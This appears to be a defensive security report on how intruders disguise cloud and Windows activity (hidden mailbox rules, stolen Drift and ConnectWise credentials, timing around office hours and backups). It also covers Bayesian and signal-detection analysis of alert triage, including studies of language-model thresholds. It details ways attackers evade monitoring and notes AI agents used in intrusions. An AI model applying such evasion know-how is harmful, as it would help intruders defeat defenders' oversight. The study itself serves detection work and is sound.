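Criminals use disguised mailbox rules mainly for business email compromise, in which they use a real or imitated business mailbox to redirect payments. According to Khalil (2026), the FBI received 24,768 complaints about this crime in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion. Those figures include cases without a mailbox rule.

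Proofpoint's *Mailbox rules in O365* describes one such fraud. An intruder took over an accounting specialist's mailbox and created a rule named "..." that moved any message with "FW: Payment Receipt" in the subject to the Archive folder. The intruder then sent a phishing message with that subject to 45 colleagues, and the rule hid any replies that warned the specialist about it. One recipient, the chief executive's assistant, opened the attachment and lost control of their account too. The intruder created a second rule in that account, also named "...", which hid messages about "Payroll enrollment", and wrote to the payroll department under that subject.

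Microsoft 365 logs when someone creates a mailbox rule (New-InboxRule) or changes one (Set-InboxRule). *M365 Exchange Inbox Phishing Evasion Rule Created*, a detection rule from the security-software company Elastic, searches for both operations. People organising their mail cause the same events. Elastic's *Microsoft 365 Suspicious Inbox Rule to Delete or Move Emails* gives new employees setting up personal filters as an example of a harmless match.

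The content of a mailbox rule is the best evidence of whether an intruder created it. Someone who wants a tidy inbox might move newsletters to a folder called "Newsletters", but few people would send messages about invoices to the folder for RSS subscriptions, which hardly anyone opens. The sign-in just before the change also matters, especially if it came from an unfamiliar place.

Proofpoint found that about 10% of the accounts that intruders took over in the last quarter of 2025 had at least one malicious mailbox rule soon afterwards. In the fastest cases the rule appeared within about five seconds, which suggests that a script created it. The five most common rule names consisted only of full stops or semicolons. Together they made up about 43% of names, including 16% that were a single full stop.

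A mailbox rule named "." is hardly disguised. It works because the mailbox's owner rarely looks at the list of rules, and Proofpoint attributes the careless names to intruders who do not expect anyone to check. *Inbox In-Fighting*, from the cyber-insurance company Coalition, describes intruders in the same mailbox who used rule names to argue with each other. A triage analyst or model given the full text of these rules would probably find many of them easy to judge. However, as with other incident figures, the best-disguised rules may be missing from these reports.

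It is also unclear how many new rules are harmless. Coalition believes legitimate rule creation is rare in most organisations, but it gives no count and sells a product that responds automatically to suspicious rules. Without that count, Proofpoint's 10% does not show how likely a new rule is to be malicious.

If a reviewer misses a malicious rule, changing the password will not remove it. A rule that forwards mail to an outside address can keep leaking messages after the intruder loses access to the account.

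### Stolen credentials for genuine applications

All three disguises require the intruder to change something, which creates an event. An intruder who steals a working token or secret from the application's vendor can avoid making that change.

In August 2025, intruders stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a website chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders used the tokens from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. They exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

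The application was real, the customer had approved it, and it already had the permissions the intruders needed. A reviewer who checked the publisher, the permissions and the consent would have found nothing wrong.

One victim, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The intruder first signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant on 12 August at 22:14, using the Salesloft integration's credential. Over the next two days the intruder listed the types of data, counted the records, studied how support cases worked, and looked up request limits. After almost 48 hours of no activity, the intruder signed in from a new address on 17 August at 11:11, exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

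An analyst could hardly have stopped so short an export, but the first suspicious sign-in came more than four days earlier. It came from an Amazon cloud address, where a business application could plausibly run, so a reviewer would have needed to know which addresses Drift normally used.

Cloudflare mentions no alert from that period. It learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens.

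The sign-ins also differed from Drift's normal ones in their user agents, the short labels that programs usually send to identify themselves when they connect to a web service. Some of the intruders' labels were those of general-purpose Python tools. Another was "Salesforce-CLI/1.0", which resembles the name of Salesforce's own command-line tool. This may have been a small disguise, although the theft did not depend on it.

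ElAhdan and colleagues explain that few organisations would have noticed because staff often set up an application's credentials once, trust them from then on, and keep no record of what the application normally does. Most genuine integrations connect from a small, stable set of addresses, so a sudden move to another network is strong evidence that the credentials have been stolen. Entra ID can restrict where an organisation's own applications connect from. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use these restrictions.

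A similar theft affected Microsoft 365 customers in October 2026, according to Huntress findings relayed in IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026). ConnectWise sells a backup service, formerly called SkyKick, that needs very broad permissions to copy customers' mail and files. An intruder obtained the application's credential, which ConnectWise kept in its own tenant, and on 15 October used it to sign in to one customer's tenant after another, a few seconds apart. The sign-ins involved no user and no MFA prompt. They came from a commercial hosting provider, whereas the real service normally connected from private addresses inside Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each customer could in principle have seen this clear difference in the sign-in log for applications.

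The number of affected tenants later rose to about 173, according to *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026). In at least one of them, a related ConnectWise application also assigned itself the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the tenant, and added new client secrets. The intruder had moved from using a genuine credential to the second disguise, a new credential on a trusted application. The change left an audit event, but under the name of a vendor that the customer already trusted to manage its systems. A backup company does not ordinarily need the Global Administrator role, so a reviewer who considered the permission and ignored the name should have escalated the event.

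According to *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and says the group used AI agents to make 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, Huntress finds its own data consistent with this and describes scripts directed by a human operator.

Intruders can also get such a credential without breaking into a vendor. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes AI agents that searched GitHub for application secrets, signed in with them, and continued the attack inside the victims' tenants.

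### Which Windows checks carry over

Most of the fields that help a reviewer judge a Windows program have a rough counterpart for a cloud application.

| Windows program | Cloud application | Limit of the cloud check |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Display name | The developer can choose almost any name |
| Original name and file contents | Application ID | It stays the same when an intruder uses a stolen credential |
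| Digital signature | Verified publisher | It identifies the developer and does not show who is using the application |
| Parent program | Account that gave consent or added the credential | The account may belong to a real employee whom a caller deceived |
| Prevalence | Number of users or tenants with the application | Drift and ConnectWise's backup service were both widely used |
| Folder | None | |

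The best way to expose a false application name is to compare the application's ID with the one the real vendor publishes, because two applications can share a name but not an ID. But an ID in a sign-in record is not proof by itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Novel OAuth Client ID Spoofing Technique Targets Cloud Environments* (2026) reports that attackers can spoof these IDs when they sign in to Entra ID.

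Cloud systems also provide evidence that Windows mostly lacks. A traditional Windows program can usually do whatever the person who started it can do, but a cloud application has an explicit list of permissions, which a reviewer can compare with the application's stated purpose. Each of the application's sign-ins has a source address, which was the clearest difference between the intruder and the real application in the Drift and ConnectWise thefts.

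A mailbox rule has no publisher, signature or permissions of its own, but it is short, and the audit record can contain all of it, including the condition and the target folder. A reviewer can therefore read exactly what the rule will do, which is rarely possible with a compiled Windows program.

A customer cannot examine the code of an application that runs on a vendor's servers, whereas an analyst can copy a suspicious file on Windows and run it in isolation. Cloudflare could reconstruct what the intruder did inside its own Salesforce tenant, but it depended on Salesloft to find out how the intruder had got the credential.

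## Incident reports: intrusions timed to working hours and maintenance windows

Windows and cloud logs record when each event happened, which is useful evidence because most people and systems keep regular hours. If an accountant who normally works from nine to five signs in at 03:00, an analyst has a reason to look more closely, even if the account and computer are the usual ones. But an intruder can wait for an hour when the activity would look normal.

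Intruders may choose an hour for quite different reasons, which are easy to confuse:

- They may work in the victim's office hours, when the owner of a stolen account would be active.
- They may work during a change or backup window, when staff expect odd activity.
- They may work at night or on a holiday, when few people are watching.

Working at night does little to disguise an intrusion and may make it look stranger than it would by day. Intruders accept this because nobody is likely to respond until morning.

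### How detectors use the hour

Canale tested several time-based detection methods in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The simplest rule flags anyone who, outside working hours, uses the tools that control the company's live services. A refined version exempts the engineer on call for emergencies. Another method uses a behaviour baseline, a record of what is normal for one person or service, to flag activity at an hour when the person has almost never been active.

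When Canale withheld the on-call schedule, the rules raised 76 false alerts a day instead of 67 and detected about the same share of attacks. The exemption therefore seems worth having, but an intruder with the on-call engineer's account could use the same tools at 03:00 without matching the rule.

Reviewers can infer less from timing alone when the activity comes from an application rather than a person. The intruder who used Drift's credential exported Cloudflare's support cases on a Sunday, but software integrations often run at weekends.

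### Working in the victim's office hours

The clearest published example is Volt Typhoon, though the evidence is tentative. CISA wrote in a February 2024 advisory that "in some instances" the group "may have abstained" from using stolen passwords outside normal working hours, to avoid alerts about unusual account activity. The advisory gives no count of such cases.

Before an intrusion, the group studied the organisation's key IT staff and typical user behaviour. It also extracted the records of successful sign-ins from one victim's domain controller, and CISA infers that it wanted to analyse when and how users signed in. This makes deliberate timing plausible, though an intruder could also use those records to identify accounts worth stealing.

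Working hours may also reflect the intruder's own schedule. An office day from 9:00 to 18:00 in Beijing runs from 20:00 to 05:00 in New York in winter, so a Chinese team's usual hours would not easily explain daytime activity on a New York network. In Guam, where the group also had victims, the same Beijing day runs from 11:00 to 20:00. Most of that falls within local office hours, so the team's activity would blend in even without deliberate timing. CISA does not say which victims showed the pattern.

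The same problem arises in Europe. A Moscow office day from 9:00 to 18:00 is 7:00 to 16:00 in Berlin in winter, so a Russian group keeping its own office hours could appear to be timing its intrusions to a German company's. Some methods also work only during the target's working hours. The callers who posed as IT support in the Salesforce thefts, for example, needed employees to answer the phone.

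An investigator could separate these explanations by comparing several victims of the same group. The group is probably adapting to its victims if its working hours shift with their time zones, and keeping its own schedule if those hours stay the same in universal time. Public holidays could also help, since a group that pauses on its own country's holidays and works through the victim's is not closely imitating the victim's staff.

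### Nights, weekends and holidays

Most of the figures on ransomware suggest that attackers act outside office hours. Sophos converted the times in its cases to each victim's local time. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published a similar figure for 2023. Semperis' *2025 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) is based on a survey instead. The last column of the table shows the figures expected if attackers had no preference about timing.

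| Source | Attacks covered | Finding | If spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | Ransomware, 2026 report | 88.1% deployed outside business hours | 70% |
| Sophos | Data theft, 2026 report | 78.9% outside business hours | 70% |
| Sophos | 321 attacks of several kinds, 2023–25 | 37.1% began between 23:00 and 03:00 | 17% |
| Mandiant | Ransomware, 2023 | 76% deployed outside work hours | 70–76% |
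| Semperis | Ransomware reported in a 2025 survey | 52% on a weekend or holiday | 29%, plus holidays |

Sophos describes business hours as 8:00 to 18:00 from Monday to Friday, which is only 50 of the week's 168 hours. On that definition, ransomware was about three times as frequent per hour outside business hours as inside them, while data theft was only about 1.6 times as frequent.

If Mandiant's "work hours" mean a 40-hour week, deployments spread evenly across the week would also fall outside them about 76% of the time, so that figure alone doesn't show that attackers chose those hours. Mandiant's remark that most of these deployments came in the early morning is better evidence that they did.

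Sophos and Semperis disagree about how often attacks fall on weekends. Sophos found that ransomware attacks were distributed almost evenly across the week, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays, which would put a little under 30% on weekends. Semperis' 52% is the share of respondents who reported an attack and placed it on a weekend or holiday. The survey covered 1,500 IT and security professionals, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and their answers may depend on what they count as the time of an attack. An intrusion that lasts three days, the median in Sophos' cases, would overlap a weekend in five cases out of seven even if it started at a random time. Sophos' times come from investigations, so they are probably more reliable, and they show that attackers prefer nights rather than weekends.

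BetaNews' *Ransomware attacks targeted at weekends and holidays* notes that the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover began on a Sunday and the one on Collins Aerospace, which disrupted several airports, began on a Friday evening. Two cases cannot settle the disagreement, and Friday evening is part of the weekend only if the term is defined broadly.

Intruders have a good reason to prefer weekends and holidays. In Semperis' survey, 78% of companies cut SOC staffing by at least half at those times, and 6% left the SOC unstaffed. SecurityBrief Asia reports that 62% of organisations cited staff work-life balance as a reason for the cuts, while 29% thought the risk of attack was lower then.

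Sophos found that intruders first tried to reach Active Directory, the Windows system that manages a network's accounts, a median of 3.4 hours after getting in. At that pace, an intruder who got in at 23:00 would first try to reach it at about 02:30.

It is harder to show that attackers choose the night on purpose. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks most likely to strike after-hours*, which covers investigations from 2017 to 2019, reports the researchers' view that some attackers "possibly intentionally" deployed ransomware after hours. Time zones may again explain some of the timing, because 23:00 to 03:00 in New York is 07:00 to 11:00 in Moscow in winter. But Sophos' four quietest hours all fell between 06:00 and noon local time. For a New York victim, that is 14:00 to 20:00 in Moscow, when an operator there could easily be at work. Moscow working hours alone would therefore not explain the timing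 well for New York victims, although Sophos' figures mix many countries.

These findings count against any general claim that intruders imitate business hours. Ransomware crews appear to care more about getting a slow response than about looking normal, and they have little left to hide once they start encrypting files. The earlier, quieter steps of the same attacks may follow a different schedule. ITPro reports that at least three days passed between the first malicious activity and the ransomware in 75% of cases, so the hour of encryption is weak evidence of when the intruder first used a stolen account. A spy who wants to stay for years has much more to gain from working during office hours, and is also less likely to appear in these samples.

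### Change windows and muted alerts

Organisations put risky changes into agreed maintenance windows so that staff expect restarts, new services and administrators signing in to many machines. Monitoring tools commonly let staff mute a machine's alerts during the window, because planned restarts would otherwise look like faults. A SOC may also mute some security alerts, or an analyst may take them less seriously.

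Canale's simulation of the exceptions that a SOC builds up over time shows why adding them is tempting. During a 12-hour learning period, the system records which rules harmless activity triggers on which accounts, machines and services. It then suppresses alerts for those combinations. This cut one rule set's false alerts from 4,310 a day to 62, but the share of attacks detected also fell from 69% to 60%.

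Such an exception applies to an account or machine at all hours. If a backup account sets off a rule every night, suppressing the rule for that account also hides the same behaviour at noon. Suppressing the rule only during the backup is safer by day, but it creates a regular gap that an intruder could find by watching the network for a few weeks.

A false alert can have a similar effect even if nobody mutes anything. To limit duplicates, the part of Canale's system that combines weak signals waits six hours after an alert before it raises another for the same account or machine. If the start of a backup raises a false alert at 01:00, an intruder who uses the backup account at 03:00 may therefore not trigger a new one.

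There is little evidence that intruders deliberately wait for a change window, despite these good reasons to think one would suit them. The incident figures above sort attacks by hour, weekday or holiday, not by the victim's change calendar. Intruders do choose names that imitate maintenance, but the names don't show that they also timed their activity to match it. The SolarWinds backdoor did nearly the opposite of exploiting a change window, staying inactive until well after the update that installed it.

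An overlap with a maintenance window is weak evidence that the intruder timed the attack to it, because many organisations do maintenance at night, when ransomware crews are also busiest. More than a third of the 321 attacks in Sophos' data began in the four hours when many companies would schedule a patch window. The intruder may have run the task at 02:10 because they had read the maintenance calendar, because the SOC had fewer staff on duty, or because it was mid-morning where they lived.

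To show that an intruder chose the timing deliberately, investigators would need evidence that the intruder had read the maintenance calendar or the change tickets, or had repeatedly stayed inactive until a maintenance window opened. They would also need a saved copy of the calendar from the time of the intrusion.

Respondents to Semperis' survey described a looser kind of timing, saying that 60% of attacks came after a major corporate event, such as a merger. Semperis' explanation is that these events distract people and make it unclear who is responsible for what. A merger can also make unfamiliar accounts and new software seem normal for months.

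### Nightly backups in a simulated company

Canale's study includes a test of how a regular maintenance job affects detection. Nightly backups between 01:00 and 04:30 raised replication traffic between the company's two sites to about 30 times its daytime level. The simulated attacks included 14 replication spikes, in which an intruder copied data between the sites at several times the normal volume. No detector that kept false alerts to a manageable number found any of these spikes.

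Canale then added two kinds of baseline for traffic volume. The hourly baseline compares traffic with the same kind of traffic at the same hour on other occasions, and the flat baseline compares it with traffic from the whole day. Both take the logarithm of the volume and compute a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a measurement and the average.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice matters. Suppose that every ten minutes the sites normally exchange 1 GB during the day and 30 GB during the backup, and that these amounts vary by about 20% within an hour. An intruder then copies an extra 5 GB in ten minutes.

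| Traffic in ten minutes | Flat z-score | Hourly z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backup at 02:00, 30 GB | 2.4 | 0 |
| Theft at noon, 6 GB in total | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| Theft during the backup, 35 GB in total | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The flat baseline, which uses one normal range for the whole day, scores an ordinary backup as more unusual than a data theft at noon. The backups widen that range so much that six times the usual daytime traffic hardly stands out. The hourly baseline flags the noon theft immediately because it compares traffic with the usual level for that hour.

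Canale's results fit this explanation. Within the full detection system, the hourly baselines detected 7 of the 14 spikes and the flat ones detected 2. The flat baselines also raised ten false alerts, all about backup traffic in the backup window, while the hourly ones raised none. On their own, the hourly baselines detected 11 of the 14 spikes. The full system missed some of these because it required a second suspicious signal before alerting on a moderate spike.

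In longer simulations with late data and changes in the organisation, the flat baselines detected no replication spikes and again raised false alerts only during backups.

Canale wrote these baselines after noticing the gap, so the test shows that a targeted fix worked on a known problem, but not how well hourly baselines would detect attacks they weren't designed for. A simulated backup is probably also more regular than a real one, which may run late, fail and restart, or grow when a new system goes live.

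In the last row of the invented example, an intruder copies the same 5 GB during the backup. This adds only about 17% to the traffic, which is within the normal variation for that hour, so the hourly baseline doesn't flag it. Hourly baselines help only when the volume is abnormal for the hour. Similarly, a baseline of the owner's working hours would miss a stolen account used for a few ordinary-looking tasks between ten and four.

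A patient intruder might also change what counts as normal. Canale's behaviour baselines keep updating after the initial period, as they must to account for a company's growth, so a theft that starts small and grows slowly could in principle become part of the baseline. A reviewer would then have to check something other than time and volume, such as where the data went or whether the backup was larger than the data it was supposed to copy.

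## When accepting the innocent explanation is correct: base rates and the cost of error

Incident reports show that intruders use these disguises, but omit the many nights when an updater's task ran and nothing was wrong. To decide whether to close the 02:10 alert, a reviewer needs to know how rare attacks are among such alerts, how far the details of this one change the odds, and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. Even a reviewer who judges all of this correctly will close some alerts that were real attacks.

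### The probability that the 02:10 task is an attack

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds of attack before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The base rate gives the odds of an attack before the evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the activity is an attack, divided by its probability if the activity is harmless. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of an attack, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

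Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 2 of every 1,000 alerts about such tasks are attacks, which gives odds of 2 to 998, and that the task has a vendor-like name in 60% of the harmless cases and 50% of the attacks. The likelihood ratio of the name is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83, so the name is slightly reassuring. It lowers the odds of an attack to about 1 to 599, a probability of 0.17%.

Counting the tasks gives the same answer. About 599 of the 998 harmless tasks have a vendor-like name, and so does one of the two attacks. An alert with such a name therefore has about a 1 in 600 chance of being an attack.

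### When an investigation is worth its cost

Suppose that a missed attack costs as much as 500 needless investigations. If the probability of an attack is *p*, closing the alert has an expected cost of 500 × *p* investigations. Escalating it wastes one investigation if the activity is harmless, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/501, or about 0.2%. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give the general formula:

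escalation threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

At a 0.17% chance of attack, closing the alert is narrowly the right decision. Investigating all 600 alerts with vendor-like names would waste 599 investigations to prevent a loss equal to 500 investigations. If the loss were equal to 700, escalating would be right. Few organisations can know the loss from a missed attack that precisely, so competent analysts could reasonably disagree about this alert.

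The reviewer could also look for a change ticket, which records a requested change and its approval. Suppose the ticket is missing in 95% of attacks and 10% of harmless cases. Its absence then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, which raises the probability of an attack from 0.17% to about 1.6%. That is roughly eight times the threshold, so the reviewer should escalate. Finding a matching ticket would instead lower the probability from 0.17% to about 0.01%.

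The table compares four simple policies on the same 1,000 alerts. It leaves out the time spent on real attacks and on looking up tickets.

| Policy | Needless investigations | Missed attacks | Total cost, in investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close every alert | 0 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Escalate every alert | 998 | 0 | 998 |
| Close only those with a vendor-like name | 399 | 1 | 899 |
| Close only those with a change ticket | 100 | 0.1 | 150 |

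Compared with closing every alert, sorting by name saves about 10% and sorting by ticket saves 85%. The 85% figure depends on the assumed 95% and 10%, and an organisation with careless ticketing would save less.

### What a disguise does to the evidence

A disguise moves the likelihood ratio of a visible feature towards 1. Suppose only 6% of malicious tasks had vendor-like names before intruders began imitating updaters. The ratio would then have been 0.1, and such a name would have lowered the probability of an attack to 0.02%. Once half of malicious tasks have such names, the ratio is 0.83. A reviewer who still uses the old ratio will underestimate the probability of an attack by a factor of about eight.

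Intruders can also overuse a disguise. If every malicious task had a vendor-like name, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.7, and the name would become weak evidence of an attack. Once reviewers have adjusted, an intruder who imitates a known feature can at most make it uninformative. Reviewers must then rely on the base rate and any evidence the intruder did not choose.

### Several innocent features from one intruder

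A reviewer may wrongly count the 02:10 task's name, tool, hour and account as four separate reasons to close the alert. If each of these innocent-looking features appears in 80% of harmless cases and 40% of attacks, its likelihood ratio is 0.5. Multiplying the four ratios gives 0.0625, which lowers the probability of an attack from 0.2% to about 1 in 8,000.

That multiplication is valid only if the features are independent both among attacks and among harmless tasks. Among attacks they probably aren't, because a single intruder chooses all four. Suppose that 40% of intruders are careful and imitate all four features, while the rest imitate none. Each feature still appears in 40% of attacks, but all four also appear together in 40%, where independence would predict 2.6%. If the features are independent among harmless tasks, all four appear together in 41% of harmless tasks. The combined ratio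 is then 0.98, and the probability of an attack is still about 0.2%.

Real intruders fall between these extremes, since many copy one or two features and neglect the others. But when a reviewer notes that the name, tool, time and account all look normal, the four observations may amount to only one piece of evidence, because a careful intruder would have copied them all.

### Suspicious combinations of ordinary events

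A reviewer can make the opposite mistake by judging related events one at a time, such as the new user, applications and permissions in the January 2024 attack on Microsoft.

Another illustrative calculation shows how much evidence is lost when alerts are judged separately. Suppose an intruder is active on a given server in 1 week out of 10,000, and three kinds of event each occur in 10% of harmless weeks and 80% of weeks with an intruder. Any one of these events alone raises the probability of an intrusion to 0.08%, which is below the 0.2% threshold, so a reviewer who judges each alert on its own closes all three.

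Now suppose that all three events occur together in 60% of weeks with an intruder and 1% of harmless weeks. The second figure would be only 0.1% if the events were independent, but some legitimate projects involve all three. The combined likelihood ratio is 60, and the probability of an intrusion is 0.6%. A reviewer who considers the week as a whole should escalate, even though no single alert justified escalation.

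In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson describes the unit of analysis problem, which is how much data a detector must examine before we can say it has missed an intrusion. Axelsson treats ten log records as one event and acknowledges that this sidesteps the question. Ten records are far too few to judge whether a detector has missed a quiet intruder who stays for months.

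### Axelsson's argument and the reply about costs

Axelsson's main argument is that false alarms limit a detector more than missed intrusions do. He imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produced a million log records a day, representing 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because harmless events greatly outnumber intrusions.

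The *base-rate fallacy* is the habit of ignoring how far harmless activity outnumbers attacks. Someone who hears that a detector is 99% accurate may assume that an alarm is 99% likely to be real. An analyst who treats most alerts as probably harmless is avoiding the fallacy.

Axelsson also expected that the person in charge would learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were real. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships. He also cited old advice that burglars should tamper with an alarm while the building is in normal use, because the staff are then accustomed to false alarms. An intruder who disguises an attack as routine administration relies on the same expectation of false alarms.

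Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, object that a required false-alarm rate is an incomplete measure, because it leaves out the costs of the two kinds of mistake. When correct decisions cost nothing, their analysis implies that responding to an alarm is cheaper than ignoring it if

*C* × *D* × *p* > *F* × (1 − *p*)

where *C* is the cost of a missed intrusion divided by the cost of a false alarm, *D* is the detection rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *p* is the base rate. This is Bayes' rule with a price attached.

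They apply the method to a 1998 test that simulated traffic at a US Air Force base, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions. With a cost ratio of 500, the best setting for one detector caught 72% of intrusions and raised false alarms in 15 of every 100,000 harmless sessions, or about 31 real alarms and 99 false ones in a day. Investigating every alarm would still be right, even though about three-quarters of them would be false.

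In their model, responding to that detector's alarms remains worthwhile until intrusions become rarer than about 1 in 15 million sessions. At that point only about one alarm in 500 is real, which is the 0.2% threshold. The costs change how unlikely an attack must be before it is reasonable to ignore an alarm, but they do not change the chance that the alarm is real.

This addresses Axelsson's calculation but not his worry about people, because the cost model assumes that the 500th investigation is as careful as the first. A person who has just seen 499 harmless alerts may not be that careful. Ulvila and Gaffney also extend the method to two detectors, which they assume are independent. An intruder using a stolen administrator's account could evade both at once, so the second detector might add less than they calculate.

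### Three faults that look like excessive trust

A reviewer who closes real attacks is not necessarily biased, as the calculation for the 02:10 task shows. A claim of bias has to identify a fault that a test could find:

- The reviewer separates attacks from harmless activity poorly.
- The reviewer separates them well enough but sets the threshold too far towards closing.
- The reviewer states a confidence that does not match how often the verdict is right.

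Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, distinguishes the first two. It assumes that each alert gives the reviewer some evidence of an attack. Attacks produce more evidence on average than harmless activity does, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer escalates any alert whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, illustrate the overlap with a scowl, which may mean anger or only concentration.

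Let *H* be the share of attacks that the reviewer escalates and *F* the share of harmless alerts that the reviewer escalates. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The two measures are:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well the reviewer separates attacks from harmless activity. The criterion measures where the reviewer's threshold for escalating lies. When escalation is the positive response, a criterion above zero means the reviewer leans towards closing alerts.

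Three hypothetical reviewers show the difference. The last column uses the earlier assumptions of 2 attacks per 1,000 alerts and a cost ratio of 500.

| Reviewer | Attacks escalated | Harmless alerts escalated | *d′* | *c* | Cost per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 | 300 |
| Ben | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 430 |
| Cleo | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 600 |

Ben and Cleo both miss 40% of attacks. Ben could catch 90% by lowering his threshold, but he would then escalate about 20% of harmless alerts, as Ana does. Cleo would have to escalate about 57% of harmless alerts to catch 90%. She needs better evidence or more skill, because telling her to be more suspicious would mostly create work.

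A criterion of zero is not automatically the right one. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, measure bias as the distance from the best criterion for the situation. For alerts, that is:

best *c* = ln[(harmless alerts ÷ attacks) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed attack)] ÷ *d′*

With 998 harmless alerts, 2 attacks and a cost ratio of 500, the rarity of attacks and their cost almost cancel out, so the best criterion is close to zero. Ben's criterion of 0.8 makes him too ready to close alerts. If a missed attack were only as costly as 50 investigations, the best criterion for Ben would be about 1.1, and he would be slightly too quick to escalate. Judging whether a reviewer is too trusting therefore requires a stated base rate and cost ratio as well as error rates.

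### Testing language models for each fault

A single accuracy figure can also hide the difference between sensitivity and criterion in language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a test of whether to call a software tool. Both scored about 65% when cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't were weighted equally. One model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. The models separated the two kinds of case about equally well (sensitivity) but leaned in opposite directions on whether to call the tool (criterion). The team shifted the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, either by adjusting models' internal activity or by training models on the output of an adjusted copy.

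Instructions may have a similar effect. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different standing instructions. The instructions mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse. They had smaller, less consistent effects on how well the models told safe requests from unsafe ones. All 13 refused more readily when the instructions emphasised refusal than when they emphasised answering. The three most advanced models received at most 30 requests each, so their individual results are imprecise.

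Neither study tested alert triage, but their results suggest that changing a model's instructions might help if it closes too many alerts because its threshold for escalating is too high. If the model can't tell an intruder's task from an administrator's, the same change would probably just increase escalations.

One way to test the threshold is to show a reviewer the same cases with different stated base rates. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this with models that judge whether a text is AI-written, telling them in the prompt that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts are. If signal detection theory describes the judgements, the stated rate should change the criterion without changing *d′*. *You shall not pass* found that when people checked identity documents, the share of fakes affected their criterion but had no measurable effect on *d′*.

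If half the alerts in a laboratory test are attacks, a reviewer who keeps the threshold that suits a SOC, where attacks are rare, will look far too trusting. Researchers who report a bias should therefore state what share of the alerts the reviewer had reason to expect would be attacks.

Confidence needs a separate test that compares the stated figures with how often the verdicts were right. Passing it is not enough, because a model that labelled all 1,000 alerts in the example harmless with a confidence of 0.998 would be perfectly calibrated and still miss both attacks. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found a milder case among models answering factual questions, where the model with the larger calibration error was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

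The confidence at which a system closes alerts also implies a cost ratio. If the 70% cut-off in Canale's system were a true probability, it would make sense only if a missed attack cost no more than about 2.3 times as much as an investigation. A cut-off of 99% implies a ratio of 99, and a ratio of 500 requires a cut-off of 99.8%. The real risk at 70% may be much lower, because a model can give that score to alerts that are almost always harmless. In that case the score is not a probability, and whoever sets the cut-off has to check past cases to find out how often alerts with that score were harmless.

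Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated different escalation thresholds on a public set of network records, treating a missed attack as 10 times as costly as a false alarm. For one simple statistical classifier, raising the threshold from 50% to 70% increased missed attacks from 23,693 to 32,490. With corrected probabilities, the cost-based threshold of 9.1% and a rule to escalate uncertain cases, missed attacks fell to 2,286, while false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. For a second classifier, the same increase from 50% to 70% added only 109 missed attacks and slightly reduced the total cost, so a higher threshold is not always harmful. No analysts took part, and the simulation assumes how they would respond to the displayed confidence.

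The formulas for *d′* and *c* are approximations because they assume that the evidence varies as much among attacks as among harmless alerts. Cacioli tested three small models and found unequal variation in all 42 conditions. A careful test of triage would therefore measure error rates at several thresholds instead of relying on one pair of figures.

### When harmless activity changes

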